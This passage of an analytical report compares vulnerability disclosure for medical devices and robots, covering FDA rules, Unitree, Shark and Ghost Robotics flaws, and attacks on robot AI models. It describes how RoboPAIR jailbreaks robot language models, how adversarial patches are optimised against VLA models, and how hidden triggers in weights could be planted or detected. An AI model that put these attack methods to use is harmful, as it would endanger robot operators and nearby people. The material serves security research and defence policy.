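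A patient could therefore sensibly decline the update, and low uptake would not by itself mean that the disclosure had failed. The best available figure comes from *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, which cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit and no pacemaker failed to pace. This result is reassuring but does not establish how large the risk is, because at a rate of 0.003%, one complete failure would be expected only in around 33,000 patients. *Pacemaker firmware update and interrogation malfunction* (Lee, Henrich and colleagues, 2019) reports one malfunction connected with an update, but a rate cannot be estimated from a single case.

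### The 30-day and 60-day steps

*Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) is the FDA's main guidance on flaws in devices already on sale. The agency issued it on 28 December 2016, four months after the Muddy Waters report, though it had published a draft that January. The guidance is still current. Its recommendations are not binding, but they explain how the FDA will apply a binding rule that requires manufacturers to promptly report certain corrections and removals of their devices.

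A manufacturer that learns of a flaw begins by estimating how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt. The FDA suggests CVSS or a similar scoring system for the ease of exploitation, and a five-step scale from temporary discomfort to death for the harm. Keeping the two estimates separate is an improvement on the industrial advisories, which mostly give operators only the CVSS score. A flaw in a thermometer may be as easy to exploit as one in an insulin pump, but only the pump can deliver a fatal dose.

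The manufacturer then has to classify the risk of patient harm as either "controlled" or "uncontrolled", taking into account any protections already in place. If the risk is controlled, a correction counts as routine maintenance, and the manufacturer can usually release it without reporting it to the FDA or having the device reviewed again.

If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer must report it. The FDA does not intend to enforce this duty, however, when the manufacturer meets four conditions:

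- It knows of no death or serious injury connected with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim compensating controls and draws up a plan for a remedy.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, tests the fix and distributes it, so that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- It belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats to medical devices, and it passes its customer notices to that organisation.

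The 30- and 60-day deadlines are conditions of an exemption from reporting. A manufacturer that misses them has to file a report, but the delay alone does not trigger a penalty. Leaving an uncontrolled risk in place is more serious, because the FDA may then treat the device as violating federal law.

The 30-day notice is due whether or not a patch is ready. In it, the manufacturer has to describe the flaw and its likely effects, give any compensating controls, and say that it is working on a remedy and will report when one is available. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer with no update ready tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks, and sends a patch by day 60. This is close to the "effective disclosure" that Dale Peterson wanted from industrial vendors.

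The FDA also accepts a compensating control as a long-term solution if it reduces the risk enough, but says that no control should create more risk than the flaw did. Both provisions would suit adversarial patches, because there may be no permanent fix for them and a hasty retraining could make a robot worse at its job.

Sixty days looks optimistic for an implant. In another of the FDA's examples, an intruder can reprogram a pacemaker or defibrillator because its password is fixed, and the hypothetical manufacturer distributes a tested emergency patch within the limit. Abbott's real pacemaker firmware arrived eight months after the guidance. This was not necessarily a missed deadline, because the FDA may have judged the remaining risk acceptable once the transmitter update was out.

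### Medtronic: closing the update network

Doctors use Medtronic's CareLink 2090 programmer to adjust the settings of heart implants. In 2017, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts found flaws in how it received updates, according to HIPAA Journal. The programmer downloaded new software over the internet through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection meant to keep outsiders out, but it did not check that the VPN was still active before starting a download. An attacker could exploit this to install other software and change how the programmer worked.

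Medtronic admitted that it responded slowly. It announced flaws in the programmer early in 2018, and Star Tribune's *Medtronic cuts cyber access to vulnerable devices* credits Rios and Butts with forcing it to do so. In August of that year, the two researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference that an attack could affect patient care. Medtronic later wrote that a further review with the FDA and the researchers had shown that an attacker could exploit some of the flaws remotely and that patients could be harmed.

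On 5 October 2018 the FDA approved a change that would block the programmers from Medtronic's network, SecurityWeek reported. The agency published its alert six days later. Healthcare IT News' *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts* reports that 34,000 devices were affected. From then on a Medtronic representative had to bring each update to the clinic on a secured USB drive.

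This closed the route for every programmer at once, without hospitals having to install anything. Few industrial fixes have come close to that. Medtronic could do it because it controlled the one network that all the programmers relied on. A developer that runs a robot model in the cloud has similar power.

But the shutdown also removed Medtronic's fastest way to deliver later corrections, including security fixes. In March 2020, 17 months after the shutdown, Medtronic (2020) wrote to customers about a security improvement related to the network. The FDA's influence on the outcome is hard to determine. The agency took part in the review that raised the estimate of the danger, but the decisive steps also came soon after a public demonstration, and either could have prompted them.

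### Section 524B: a disclosure plan and a parts list

In December 2022 Congress made part of the FDA's advice compulsory by adding Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, effective 29 March 2023. The section covers any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, whoever applies to the FDA to sell such a device must meet the requirements.

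The applicant must submit a plan, including coordinated disclosure, for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. The applicant must also make patches available. Patches for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk can wait for a regular, reasonably justified update cycle, but critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks must be patched as soon as possible. The law requires only that the plan provide for action "in a reasonable time" and does not make 30 and 60 days deadlines.

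The applicant also has to give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device. This list matters when a flaw is in a component that many companies use. In 2021, for example, attackers were exploiting Log4j, a common piece of software for recording system events, and the FDA had to ask manufacturers to check whether their products contained it. With a complete set of lists, someone could look that up. However, the statute does not itself require manufacturers to share the lists with hospitals. An equivalent for robots would have to name the base model and visual encoder as well as the ordinary software.

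Section 524B applies to new applications. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2012 can stay in use without a disclosure plan or a parts list, although Congress left the agency's other powers over older devices intact. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so devices covered by the law will reach most wards slowly.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the current advice on how to comply, replacing a version from June 2025. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the 2026 version added no technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new quality management rules. Manufacturers also have to consider the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to obtain payment. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, treats device cybersecurity failures as a possible ground for such cases.

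### Contec: a backdoor or a bad design

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. Its maker is based in China, and other companies sell it under their own names. Epsimed's version is called the MN-120. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA both issued warnings about the monitor after an anonymous researcher reported several flaws.

In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, CISA reports that its analysts found a hidden function tied to a fixed internet address in every version of the patient monitor's software they examined. They also found that the monitor could leak patient data to an outside party.

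Claroty, a security company, thought insecure design was the better explanation. It identified the fixed addresses as those of a "CMS" server and a server for HL7, a standard format for exchanging hospital data. Patient monitors ordinarily connect to such servers, so the addresses fit a careless default setting at least as well as a plan to spy. Claroty still did not consider the monitor safe. Its researchers had demonstrated a working attack on it at a company conference in 2022, and on 25 February 2025 CISA added another flaw they had reported, in which the monitor's update program bypasses the device's network settings to contact a fixed address.

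The two sides agreed on most of what the software did but disagreed about why it was written that way. Intent is rarely clear from code alone, because a lazy programmer and a malicious one can write the same line. Intent hardly mattered for a hospital's immediate decision. CISA, following the FDA's recommendation, advised users to take the monitors off their networks. Intent would matter more if Contec later offered an update, because a hospital that believed the company had planted a backdoor would have little reason to trust its patch.

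The disclosure system looks worse on timing, since the official warnings came more than two years after Claroty's demonstration. A conference talk was evidently no substitute for an advisory, particularly for hospitals whose monitors were sold under another company's name. The FDA published a list of the relabelled versions it knew of, and someone who finds a flaw in a widely copied robot model would need a similar list.

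### More advisories, with little evidence on installed fixes

Disclosure of flaws in medical devices has increased since the 2016 guidance. MedCrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025) puts the rise in the rate of medical advisories from ICS-CERT at 386%. MedCrypt sells security products to device makers, but the FDA's own list also shows an increase. It contains two alerts from before 2017, fifteen from 2017 to 2022, and one since then, the Contec warning.

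The FDA's guidance may explain some of the increase in medical advisories. But industrial advisories increased more than sevenfold between 2011 and 2025, even though industrial equipment has no equivalent of the FDA. The two rates cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but researchers were paying more attention to connected equipment of every kind, and medical advisories would probably have multiplied without the guidance too.

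Disclosure is also uneven across the industry. MedCrypt found that only 27 of the 40 largest manufacturers had a public programme for receiving reports, eight years after the FDA had recommended one. Four companies (Baxter, BD, Medtronic and Philips) accounted for 200 of the 433 vulnerabilities. Their products may be less secure than their competitors', but it seems at least as likely that these companies look harder for flaws and publish more of them. A hospital that avoided them because of these numbers could end up with equipment whose flaws nobody had reported.

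MedCrypt also reports that references to patches fell by 22% in 2024, the year after section 524B took effect. The drop is disappointing, but it is weak evidence of the law's effect because many of that year's advisories presumably concerned older devices that the law does not cover.

FDA's *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, an infographic for the tenth anniversary of the agency's cybersecurity team, counts 479 vulnerabilities and 68 recalls. Under the U.S. Code, recalls include corrections that manufacturers make on their own initiative and must report, so a recalled device may have stayed in place and received new software.

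None of these figures measures how many devices in use have received a fix. Most hospital equipment is on internal networks, so researchers cannot track it from outside as they did with industrial controllers. *Why many existing medical devices fall short*, in Today's Medical Developments, cites a security firm's finding that 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. That figure includes office equipment as well as infusion pumps, and the firm had a commercial interest in the finding.

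Hospitals may also struggle to use the warnings they receive. Groups representing healthcare providers and patients told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they did not always know whom to contact in the government and had difficulty understanding its vulnerability notices. Industrial advisories have a similar problem, and the FDA's involvement has not removed it for medical devices.

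### The two fields side by side

| | Industrial control systems | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who can compel a fix | ICS-CERT and CISA can publish a flaw but cannot order a repair | The FDA can order a recall and can take action over an uncontrolled risk |
| Time from report to advisory | **No good data** on the typical time. ICS-CERT may publish after 45 days if a vendor does not cooperate; Dragos waited over 90 days in several cases | **No good data** on the typical time. About five months for St. Jude's transmitter and a year for its pacemakers |
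| Share of advisories with a fix | 74% offered a patch or mitigation from the vendor in 2025, by Dragos's count | **No good data** on the share. MedCrypt found 22% fewer references to patches in 2024 |
| Fixes installed | Over about four years, 0.5% to 1.8% of factory controllers and 22% to 30% of building controllers showed any update | 25% of pacemaker patients at their next visit, in one study. **No good data** for pumps and monitors |
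| Harm caused by updates | **No good data**, though fear of a stoppage is a common reason for delay | A 0.003% risk of complete failure for the pacemaker update. **No good data** for other devices |
| Known harm from attacks | Wrecked centrifuges in Iran; a brief shutdown of a Minnesota town's water plant in 2026 | The FDA knows of no injuries or deaths in the cases it has listed |

Device law directly provides the power to compel a fix and requires manufacturers to have a disclosure plan. Regulation very probably also gives medical manufacturers a reason to warn customers within 30 days, before a patch exists. A group of industrial vendors recommended something similar in a framework published in 2012, but vendors that ignored it faced no consequences.

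The higher uptake of the pacemaker update owes more to routine medical care than to the FDA. Heart patients see a specialist regularly, and the specialist has the equipment to install new firmware in three minutes. Factory controllers have no equivalent routine visit. Building controllers, which have maintenance contracts, had about the same uptake as pacemakers without any help from the FDA. For robots, this suggests that an integrator with a service contract could do more to get fixes installed than a legal duty on the developer to produce them.

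Regulation should get little credit for the absence of known patient harm. Criminals and hostile states may have had less interest in pacemakers than in waterworks. The FDA's guidance also warns that medical devices may not be able to detect an attack, and a doctor who sees a pump deliver the wrong dose is likely to suspect a fault or a typing error. The industrial figures may also omit attacks that nobody recognized.

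The FDA's presence seems to have made the least difference to speed. Medtronic took until October 2018 to close an attack route that researchers had identified in 2017, and St. Jude's pacemaker patients waited a year for a fix. Some of that time went into testing, which matters a great deal when a failed update can stop someone's heart. A vendor of industrial controllers can release a patch and leave each operator to judge whether it is safe to install. Doctors deciding whether to install Abbott's update had an estimate of its failure rate, but industrial operators have seldom had anything as useful.

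## How attacks on robots and their models are disclosed today

Most robot makers have dealt with security researchers for only a few years, and few answer to a regulator with the FDA's powers. Even so, people who find flaws in robot software now usually warn the maker privately before they publish, and dated records exist for several recent cases. Attacks on the models inside robots are much less well documented.

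### Unitree and UniPwn

Much of the evidence comes from the robots of one company, Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots and humanoids. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is because researchers can afford to buy them. Expensive industrial robots may have just as many flaws that nobody outside the factory has looked for.

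In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a way to take over four models of Unitree robot, the Go2, B2, G1 and H1, by Bluetooth, which they called UniPwn. Owners use Bluetooth to give a new robot the name and password of the local Wi-Fi network. The robots encrypted this exchange, but they all used the same keys, and anyone with those keys could log in by sending the word "unitree". An attacker could then send a command in place of the Wi-Fi password, and the robot would run it with full privileges. An infected robot could also scan for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them.

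The finders contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, by email and through one of its public code repositories, according to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). AHA! is a group of security researchers that can assign CVE numbers. On 20 July Unitree indicated that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped replying that month. By then Makris had posted the keys on X. On 20 September, 129 days after their first message, the finders published everything else, including a working attack that reboots the robot.

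Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Like RuggedCom, it had quickly promised fixes in response to bad publicity, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that Unitree's recent updates did not address the flaw.

The finders also tried to warn an operator, the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he would have given them the details before publication, but they ignored him. An operator may well mistake a stranger's unexpected message about a flaw for a fraud or a sales pitch. Mayoral-Vilches advised operators to connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off its Bluetooth, which they could do without Unitree's help.

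### A leaked report and a new reporting programme

Unitree handled its next case much better, though the embargo leaked. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the case in unusual detail. Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2 robot dog in October 2025 and within two days found they could run their own programs on it without logging in. They wrote to Unitree on 29 October to ask where to send a report. Unitree replied the next day and asked them to try the attack on newer firmware. The attack failed there, so they found another route to the same vulnerable code, through the database of the robot's phone app.

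The two had put their technical report on an unlisted web page and given the address only to Unitree. On 6 November someone shared it outside the company, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the link on X. Laflamme believes the researcher made an honest mistake, and the post soon came down, but a working attack had been public more than three months before the patch. An embargo on a robot model with many integrators would have to hold among many more recipients.

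Unitree's security team reproduced both attacks by 18 November and opened an official reporting programme the next day. It released a patch on 24 February 2026, and Laflamme published his account three days later. He called the team prompt and respectful but thought it was badly understaffed. Unitree will probably leave one of the two flaws in the education version of the Go2 because of that version's intended use. Its buyers presumably want to program the robot freely, so the open access is partly a feature, as it was in industrial protocols that never checked who sent a command.

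The company's reputation was slower to recover. In the same week of February, Makris published a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware updates, along with tools that exploit it. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), nobody had tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". The flaw appeared to affect every robot Unitree was selling. An attacker who could get altered firmware onto a robot could destroy the robot or install a lasting backdoor, but there was no publicly known way to load the firmware without the owner's knowledge.

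Unitree's reporting programme had been open for three months by then. Makris had reason to distrust the company after UniPwn and an earlier backdoor he had found in its Go1 robot, but Laflamme's experience suggests that Unitree would have answered a private report. Releasing the tools without first reporting privately gave Unitree no time to prepare and owners no new protection.

### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the education version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, the G1 EDU. He found a chain of flaws, which he called UniBLEed, that again began with Bluetooth and ended in control of the computer that moves the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted package containing the robot's secret key. Only Unitree's cloud service could open the package, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account,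 without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and then overflow a small area of memory in its Bluetooth program to run commands.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, about two months after the report, and paid Laflamme $5,000. The check blocked the demonstrated attack on every G1 EDU without any action by owners. The memory flaw remained in the robots' firmware, which takes longer to fix.

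Laflamme published on 27 August. The Hacker News could not verify any fixed firmware version at the time (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the exploit chain, though Laflamme had not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

The cloud fix had already removed most of the danger, so publishing five days before the firmware was less hasty than it looks. After July an attacker needed either the robot's key or an account linked to that robot. Laflamme had also tested the spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room, so the risk to a large fleet was uncertain. The formal advisory, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal*, covers a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot service that Laflamme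 had used as one step in the attack. It lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected, so owners can at least check which version they have.

### Shark vacuums and the Vision 60

In March 2026 a researcher who uses the name tokay0 reported a flaw in Shark robot vacuums to their maker, SharkNinja. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service. An attacker could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same region, because the service did not limit what each certificate could be used for. The researcher used this flaw to control a second vacuum of his own. On some models an attacker could watch live video and read the stored map of the home.

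CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) says that SharkNinja had acknowledged tokay0's report but not fixed the flaw when he published it on 13 July, after the usual 90 days had passed. He withheld the attack code. In 24 hours of watching one region, he had counted about 1.5 million vacuums, of which at least 673,816 appeared to be vulnerable. Coverage in the technology press soon followed, including *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) on 17 July. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July.

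SharkNinja did not fix the flaw during four months of private contact, but fixed it completely after a week of publicity. The company may already have been working on the repair, but the timing makes that hard to believe, particularly since the repair was a change to cloud settings that owners did not have to install. SharkNinja's disclosure policy promises regular updates on reported flaws until they are resolved, according to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026). Tokay0's decision to publish the explanation without the code seems about right, because owners could disconnect their vacuums while an attacker still had to extract a certificate and work out the commands, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

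Reporting flaws through a coordinator has not led to a fix for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, coordinated two sets of reports on the robot. Its first advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published on 17 October, lists three flaws. The worst scores 9.2 out of 10 for severity and lets an attacker record the signals between the robot and its control tablet, copy them and send any command. INCIBE's second advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, lists three new flaws in the robot's phone app. One gives anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi access to its camera feeds, movements and emergency stop, and another lets an attacker lock out the real operator.

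Both advisories state under "Solution" that none has been reported, and neither suggests a temporary measure. They also don't give the date Ghost Robotics first heard of the flaws, so an outsider cannot judge whether the company had a fair chance to respond. A careful operator could work out some precautions from the descriptions, such as guarding the robot's open network sockets, since any device plugged into them joins the robot's network. But Reid Wightman thought an industrial advisory should include such precautions.

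| Flaw | Maker notified | Made public | Fix | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (four Unitree models) | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | None confirmed by 7 October 2025 | Full description and a working attack |
| Two flaws in Unitree's Go2 | 29 October 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 24 February 2026, probably not complete for the education version | Detailed technical account |
| Unitree firmware key | Never, before publication | Late February 2026 | None at publication | Description and working tools |
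| UniBLEed (Unitree G1 EDU) | May or June 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud in July, firmware reported on 1 September | Detailed technical account |
| Shark vacuums | March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026, in the cloud | Technical account without attack code |
| Vision 60, first three flaws | **No date given** | 17 October 2025 | None reported | Short descriptions |
| Vision 60, next three flaws | **No date given** | 27 July 2026 | None reported | Short descriptions |

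The quickest fixes in these cases were in cloud services. Changes to the robots' own software took longer or never came. Fixes to a model that runs on the robot itself would also be slower, even if its developer knew how to repair it.

### Robots in CISA's advisories

CISA's advisory system for industrial equipment also covers robots, including household ones. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* (2025) describes flaws in a robot vacuum and its charging station. CISA first published the advisory on 15 May 2025 and updated it on 10 July, when a mitigation had become available for all the affected devices. Evidently, CISA can use the system for robots with ordinary software flaws and can publish before every affected device has a remedy.

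A later CISA advisory, from September 2026, told owners of two Eufy vacuums, the Omni C20 and the X10 Pro Omni, to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October CISA corrected this to 1.4.6 for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro, as 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026) reports. An X10 Pro owner with version 3.1.35 would have concluded from the original advisory that the vacuum was safe. An advisory on a base model that dozens of companies have fine-tuned and renumbered will need a great deal of checking, since CISA and a vendor can mix up the version numbers of just two vacuums.

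Many small robot makers do not yet handle vulnerability reports at all. In 2017, the security company IOActive recommended that robot makers add encryption, authentication and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. When it examined three consumer robots nine years later, none had any of the basic protections it had recommended (IOActive, 2026). One of them, an exoskeleton (a powered frame that a person wears), accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away without a login.

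### What the robot flaw database counts

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often makers fix flaws, because journalists prefer to report dramatic cases. A public database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software, launched on 2 December 2026, provides a broader count. Its creators, the Robotic Hacking Community, have ties to DEF CON, a hacker conference. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

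The group assessed 1,134 records, of which 255 concerned robots. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws (65.5%) over a network, with no login and no action by the user. The group also judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and that such attacks have not been demonstrated for all 81.

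The 49.8% figure probably underestimates how many robot flaws have a fix, because a maker can repair a flaw without announcing it, which leaves the database no evidence to record. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can find the correction in the project's public history, which would raise the recorded share of AI flaws with a fix. Even so, differences in record-keeping alone probably don't explain the 40-point gap between the two. Robot makers also have to test firmware updates on physical machines, and some, like Ghost Robotics, have reported no solution at all.

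Dragos's figure of 74% for industrial advisories also counts mitigations that leave the flaw in place, so it is not proof that robot makers are worse. Neither figure measures how many operators installed the fix.

The 90% repair rate for AI software refers to programs with disclosed weaknesses, so it is not evidence that developers can repair a model's response to a printed patch. The database's backers also have an interest in the subject. The security company VicOne helped to build it, and CTFtime, a listing site for hacking competitions, describes the related Robotic Hacking Village as the work of researchers from VicOne's LAB R7.

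Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier community list of robot flaws and committed the company to a 90-day disclosure deadline for new ones, the same period that tokay0 gave SharkNinja.

### CVEs for the code around a model

Some vulnerabilities in the software used to run robot foundation models already have CVE numbers. One is in LeRobot, an open-source toolkit from Hugging Face that can run a model on a server and send its actions to a robot over the network. Vulners, a vulnerability search engine, lists it as CVE-2026-25874, with a severity score of 9.3, and says it affects versions up to 0.5.1. The server and the robot exchange data in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the data. Neither side checks who sent the data, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can run commands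 on it.

This flaw is in the server's software, not in what the model learned. It would be just as dangerous if the server held a perfect model or no model at all, and a programmer can fix it by choosing a safer format and requiring a login. NVIDIA's 2025 security bulletins for GR00T described the same kind of flaw, code injection through a Python component. A CVE that names a robot model therefore doesn't show that the CVE system has accepted adversarial attacks on models.

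An attacker can still combine the two kinds of flaw. Someone who breaks into the server could copy a private fine-tuned model and use its weights to prepare a white-box attack, or replace the model with one that contains a hidden trigger. Laflamme listed tampering with the G1's onboard AI models among the things an intruder could do. There is an established process for reporting the login flaw to a vendor and publishing an advisory, and fixing the flaw would also make some attacks on the model harder.

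### Attacks on the models

In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced RoboPAIR, an early attack on AI-controlled robots. The program automatically writes prompts to make a robot's language model accept harmful instructions. The researchers tested it on a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled robot from Clearpath and Unitree's Go2. They followed the usual order of disclosure, sharing their findings with the robots' manufacturers and leading AI companies before releasing the work.

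Private notice was fairly straightforward for RoboPAIR because each target was a particular product with an identifiable maker. An attack on a base model may have been tried only in simulation, on weights that anyone can download, so the researchers need no robot, customer account or contact with a vendor. *SABER*'s edited instructions worked against six VLAs, so private notice would probably have meant writing to several developers, none of which could be sure of reaching every integrator.

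It is unclear how often researchers who published VLA attacks in 2025 and 2026 notified developers first. Academic papers seldom come with a dated timeline like Laflamme's, and a paper that doesn't mention a private notice is weak evidence that nobody sent one. It is easier to establish what researchers released with their papers. Eliot Jones and colleagues, for example, released all the code for their 2025 study *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, which used text to take control of a robot's actions.

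In security, publishing a working attack before a fix exists is a deliberate and contested choice, as it was for Project Basecamp. Machine learning researchers normally publish their code so that others can check results and test defences, and they may not think of releasing an attack as a disclosure decision. That is somewhat justified when the study concerns an older research model such as OpenVLA, which few if any factories are likely to depend on. It is harder to justify for models like GR00T that manufacturers are deploying, especially if the same attack transfers to them.

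### Who accepts a report about a model's behaviour

A finder who does want to give private notice needs someone willing to treat the finding as a security report. VicOne's laboratory, LAB R7, which can assign CVE numbers, invites such reports most explicitly. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers AI systems that control physical behaviour, specifically including their "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic". An adversarial patch disrupts perception, so it appears to be covered. The laboratory promises to reproduce the problem, reserve a CVE number, work with the vendor on a fix and publish after an agreed period.

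The policy does not specify whether "logic" includes what a model has learned as well as written code. Its procedure has a step for "Remediation & Patching" before publication, with no alternative for a flaw that has no patch. The laboratory can validate a finding and give it a number, but only the developer can retrain the base model.

Developers' own rules therefore matter more, but those written for AI products do not necessarily suit robots. Under its October 2023 criteria, Google accepted reports of adversarial inputs that an attacker could reliably use to fool a security control, and excluded wrong outputs with no convincing attack scenario or feasible path to harm. Google wrote these criteria before it released Gemini Robotics, and a robot arm's vision model is not a security control in the ordinary sense. Someone who found an adversarial patch that makes the arm swing towards a worker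 could make a good case for the harm, but might still have to argue that Google's programme covers the report.

Robot software projects offer a better model for the legal protection of people who find flaws. Open Robotics' *REP 2006* covers ROS, a widely used set of open-source programs for building robots. The organisation promises not to take legal action against people who find and report flaws in good faith. It makes an exception for tests on working robots without the consent of the owner or operator, because someone could get hurt. The same exception would suit adversarial patches. Researchers can try a patch in simulation or on their own robots, as Laflamme and tokay0 did with their attacks, but they should not try it on someone else's working robots without consent.

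## Deciding what kind of flaw has been found and who could fix it

Suppose a researcher finds that a robot arm drops its load whenever a certain sticker is in view. The cause could be a bug in the program that handles the camera images, a trigger somebody planted in the model's weights, or a weakness the model acquired during ordinary training. Each cause has a different fix, so the researcher needs to identify it before deciding whom to tell, how long to wait and what to publish.

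### Four kinds of finding

A **software flaw around the model**, such as the LeRobot server that runs commands from anyone who can reach it, is the easiest to deal with. The finder can check for such a flaw by swapping in a different model; if the attack still works, the model is not the cause. Whoever maintains the software can fix it. In the recent robot cases, Unitree and SharkNinja mostly took two to four months from the first report to fix flaws. Keeping the flaw secret is useful until a fix exists.

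A **hidden trigger** is in one particular set of released weights. The finder can check for one by testing the same object on an earlier release or on a copy that came directly from the developer. If only one file reacts, somebody has probably tampered with it. The hosting site can withdraw that file within hours, but integrators that have already built on it must fine-tune a clean copy and test their robots again. They still have their own demonstrations, so this might take weeks rather than months, though there is no good data on this. Secrecy is less useful than for a software flaw, because the person who planted the trigger already knows about it and more integrators may download the file while the finder stays silent.

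**An attack made for one model** might be a patch optimised against OpenVLA's weights. The developer can retrain the model to resist that patch, and an integrator can add a program to look for it. Keeping the patch secret helps more if the weights are closed, because an attacker with access to open weights can compute another. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the patch also works on fine-tuned copies and related models.

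A **general technique** is a recipe for making such attacks. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, give the formula behind the 2025 patch attack that destabilises a robot's movements. The attacker searches for the patch that maximises

E‖a − a_adv‖²,

where *a* is the correct action, *a_adv* is the action the model outputs with the patch in view, and E is the average over demonstrations of many tasks. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular robot. No company can withdraw or correct it, and researchers have known about adversarial patches since 2017 without finding a general cure. Keeping such a technique secret does little good unless it is new and hard to guess.

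A finder can easily mistake an attack on one model for a general technique. Wang and colleagues studied seven published patch attacks and could not directly apply four of them to π0, because those four depend on OpenVLA's division of movements into numbered steps, whereas π0 uses flow matching. Another attack, UPA-RFAS, cut OpenVLA's success to zero in all four groups of simulated tasks, but π0 still succeeded 53% of the time in its worst group and 97% in its best. A finder who has tested an attack only on OpenVLA should report it as an attack on OpenVLA. Otherwise, companies with other models may spend weeks on a problem that barely affects them.

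### Retraining, masks and limits on movement

The developer's usual remedy is adversarial training, which means adding attacked images to the training data. *CWE-1039*, an entry in the public catalogue of weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, recommends it. The entry also suggests using several models to check one another, and handing control to a person or a simpler program when a model's confidence is abnormally high or low.

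Adversarial training leaves the model open to new adversarial patches, and it is slow to reach robots because every integrator has to repeat its own fine-tuning and tests. There is no good public data on how long this takes, but several months seems a fair guess for a model with many integrators.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Their program covers part of each camera image with a blank square and repeats this with the square in many different places. It spaces the squares so that at least one of them will completely hide any patch up to a fixed size. If the patch is at most P pixels wide, each square is M pixels wide and neighbouring squares start s pixels apart, this works when

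P ≤ M − s + 1.

Squares of 75 pixels, for example, can deal with a patch of 38 pixels if they start no more than 38 pixels apart.

The patch's location is unknown, so the program takes the model's action for an image with one square covered, then covers each of the other places as well, one at a time, and compares the resulting actions. One of these second squares must cover the patch, so if the action barely changes whichever second square is covered, the patch cannot have had much influence on it. The program then certifies that action and the robot carries it out. If no action passes this test, the robot carries out the most consistent one without a certificate.

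The guarantee covers any patch within the size limit, including one designed by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. But the limit applies to the patch's size in the camera image, so an attacker could exceed it by printing a larger patch or placing it closer to the lens. A certificate also means only that the robot acted much as it would have with the patch hidden, so the task can still fail if the model performs badly with part of its view covered.

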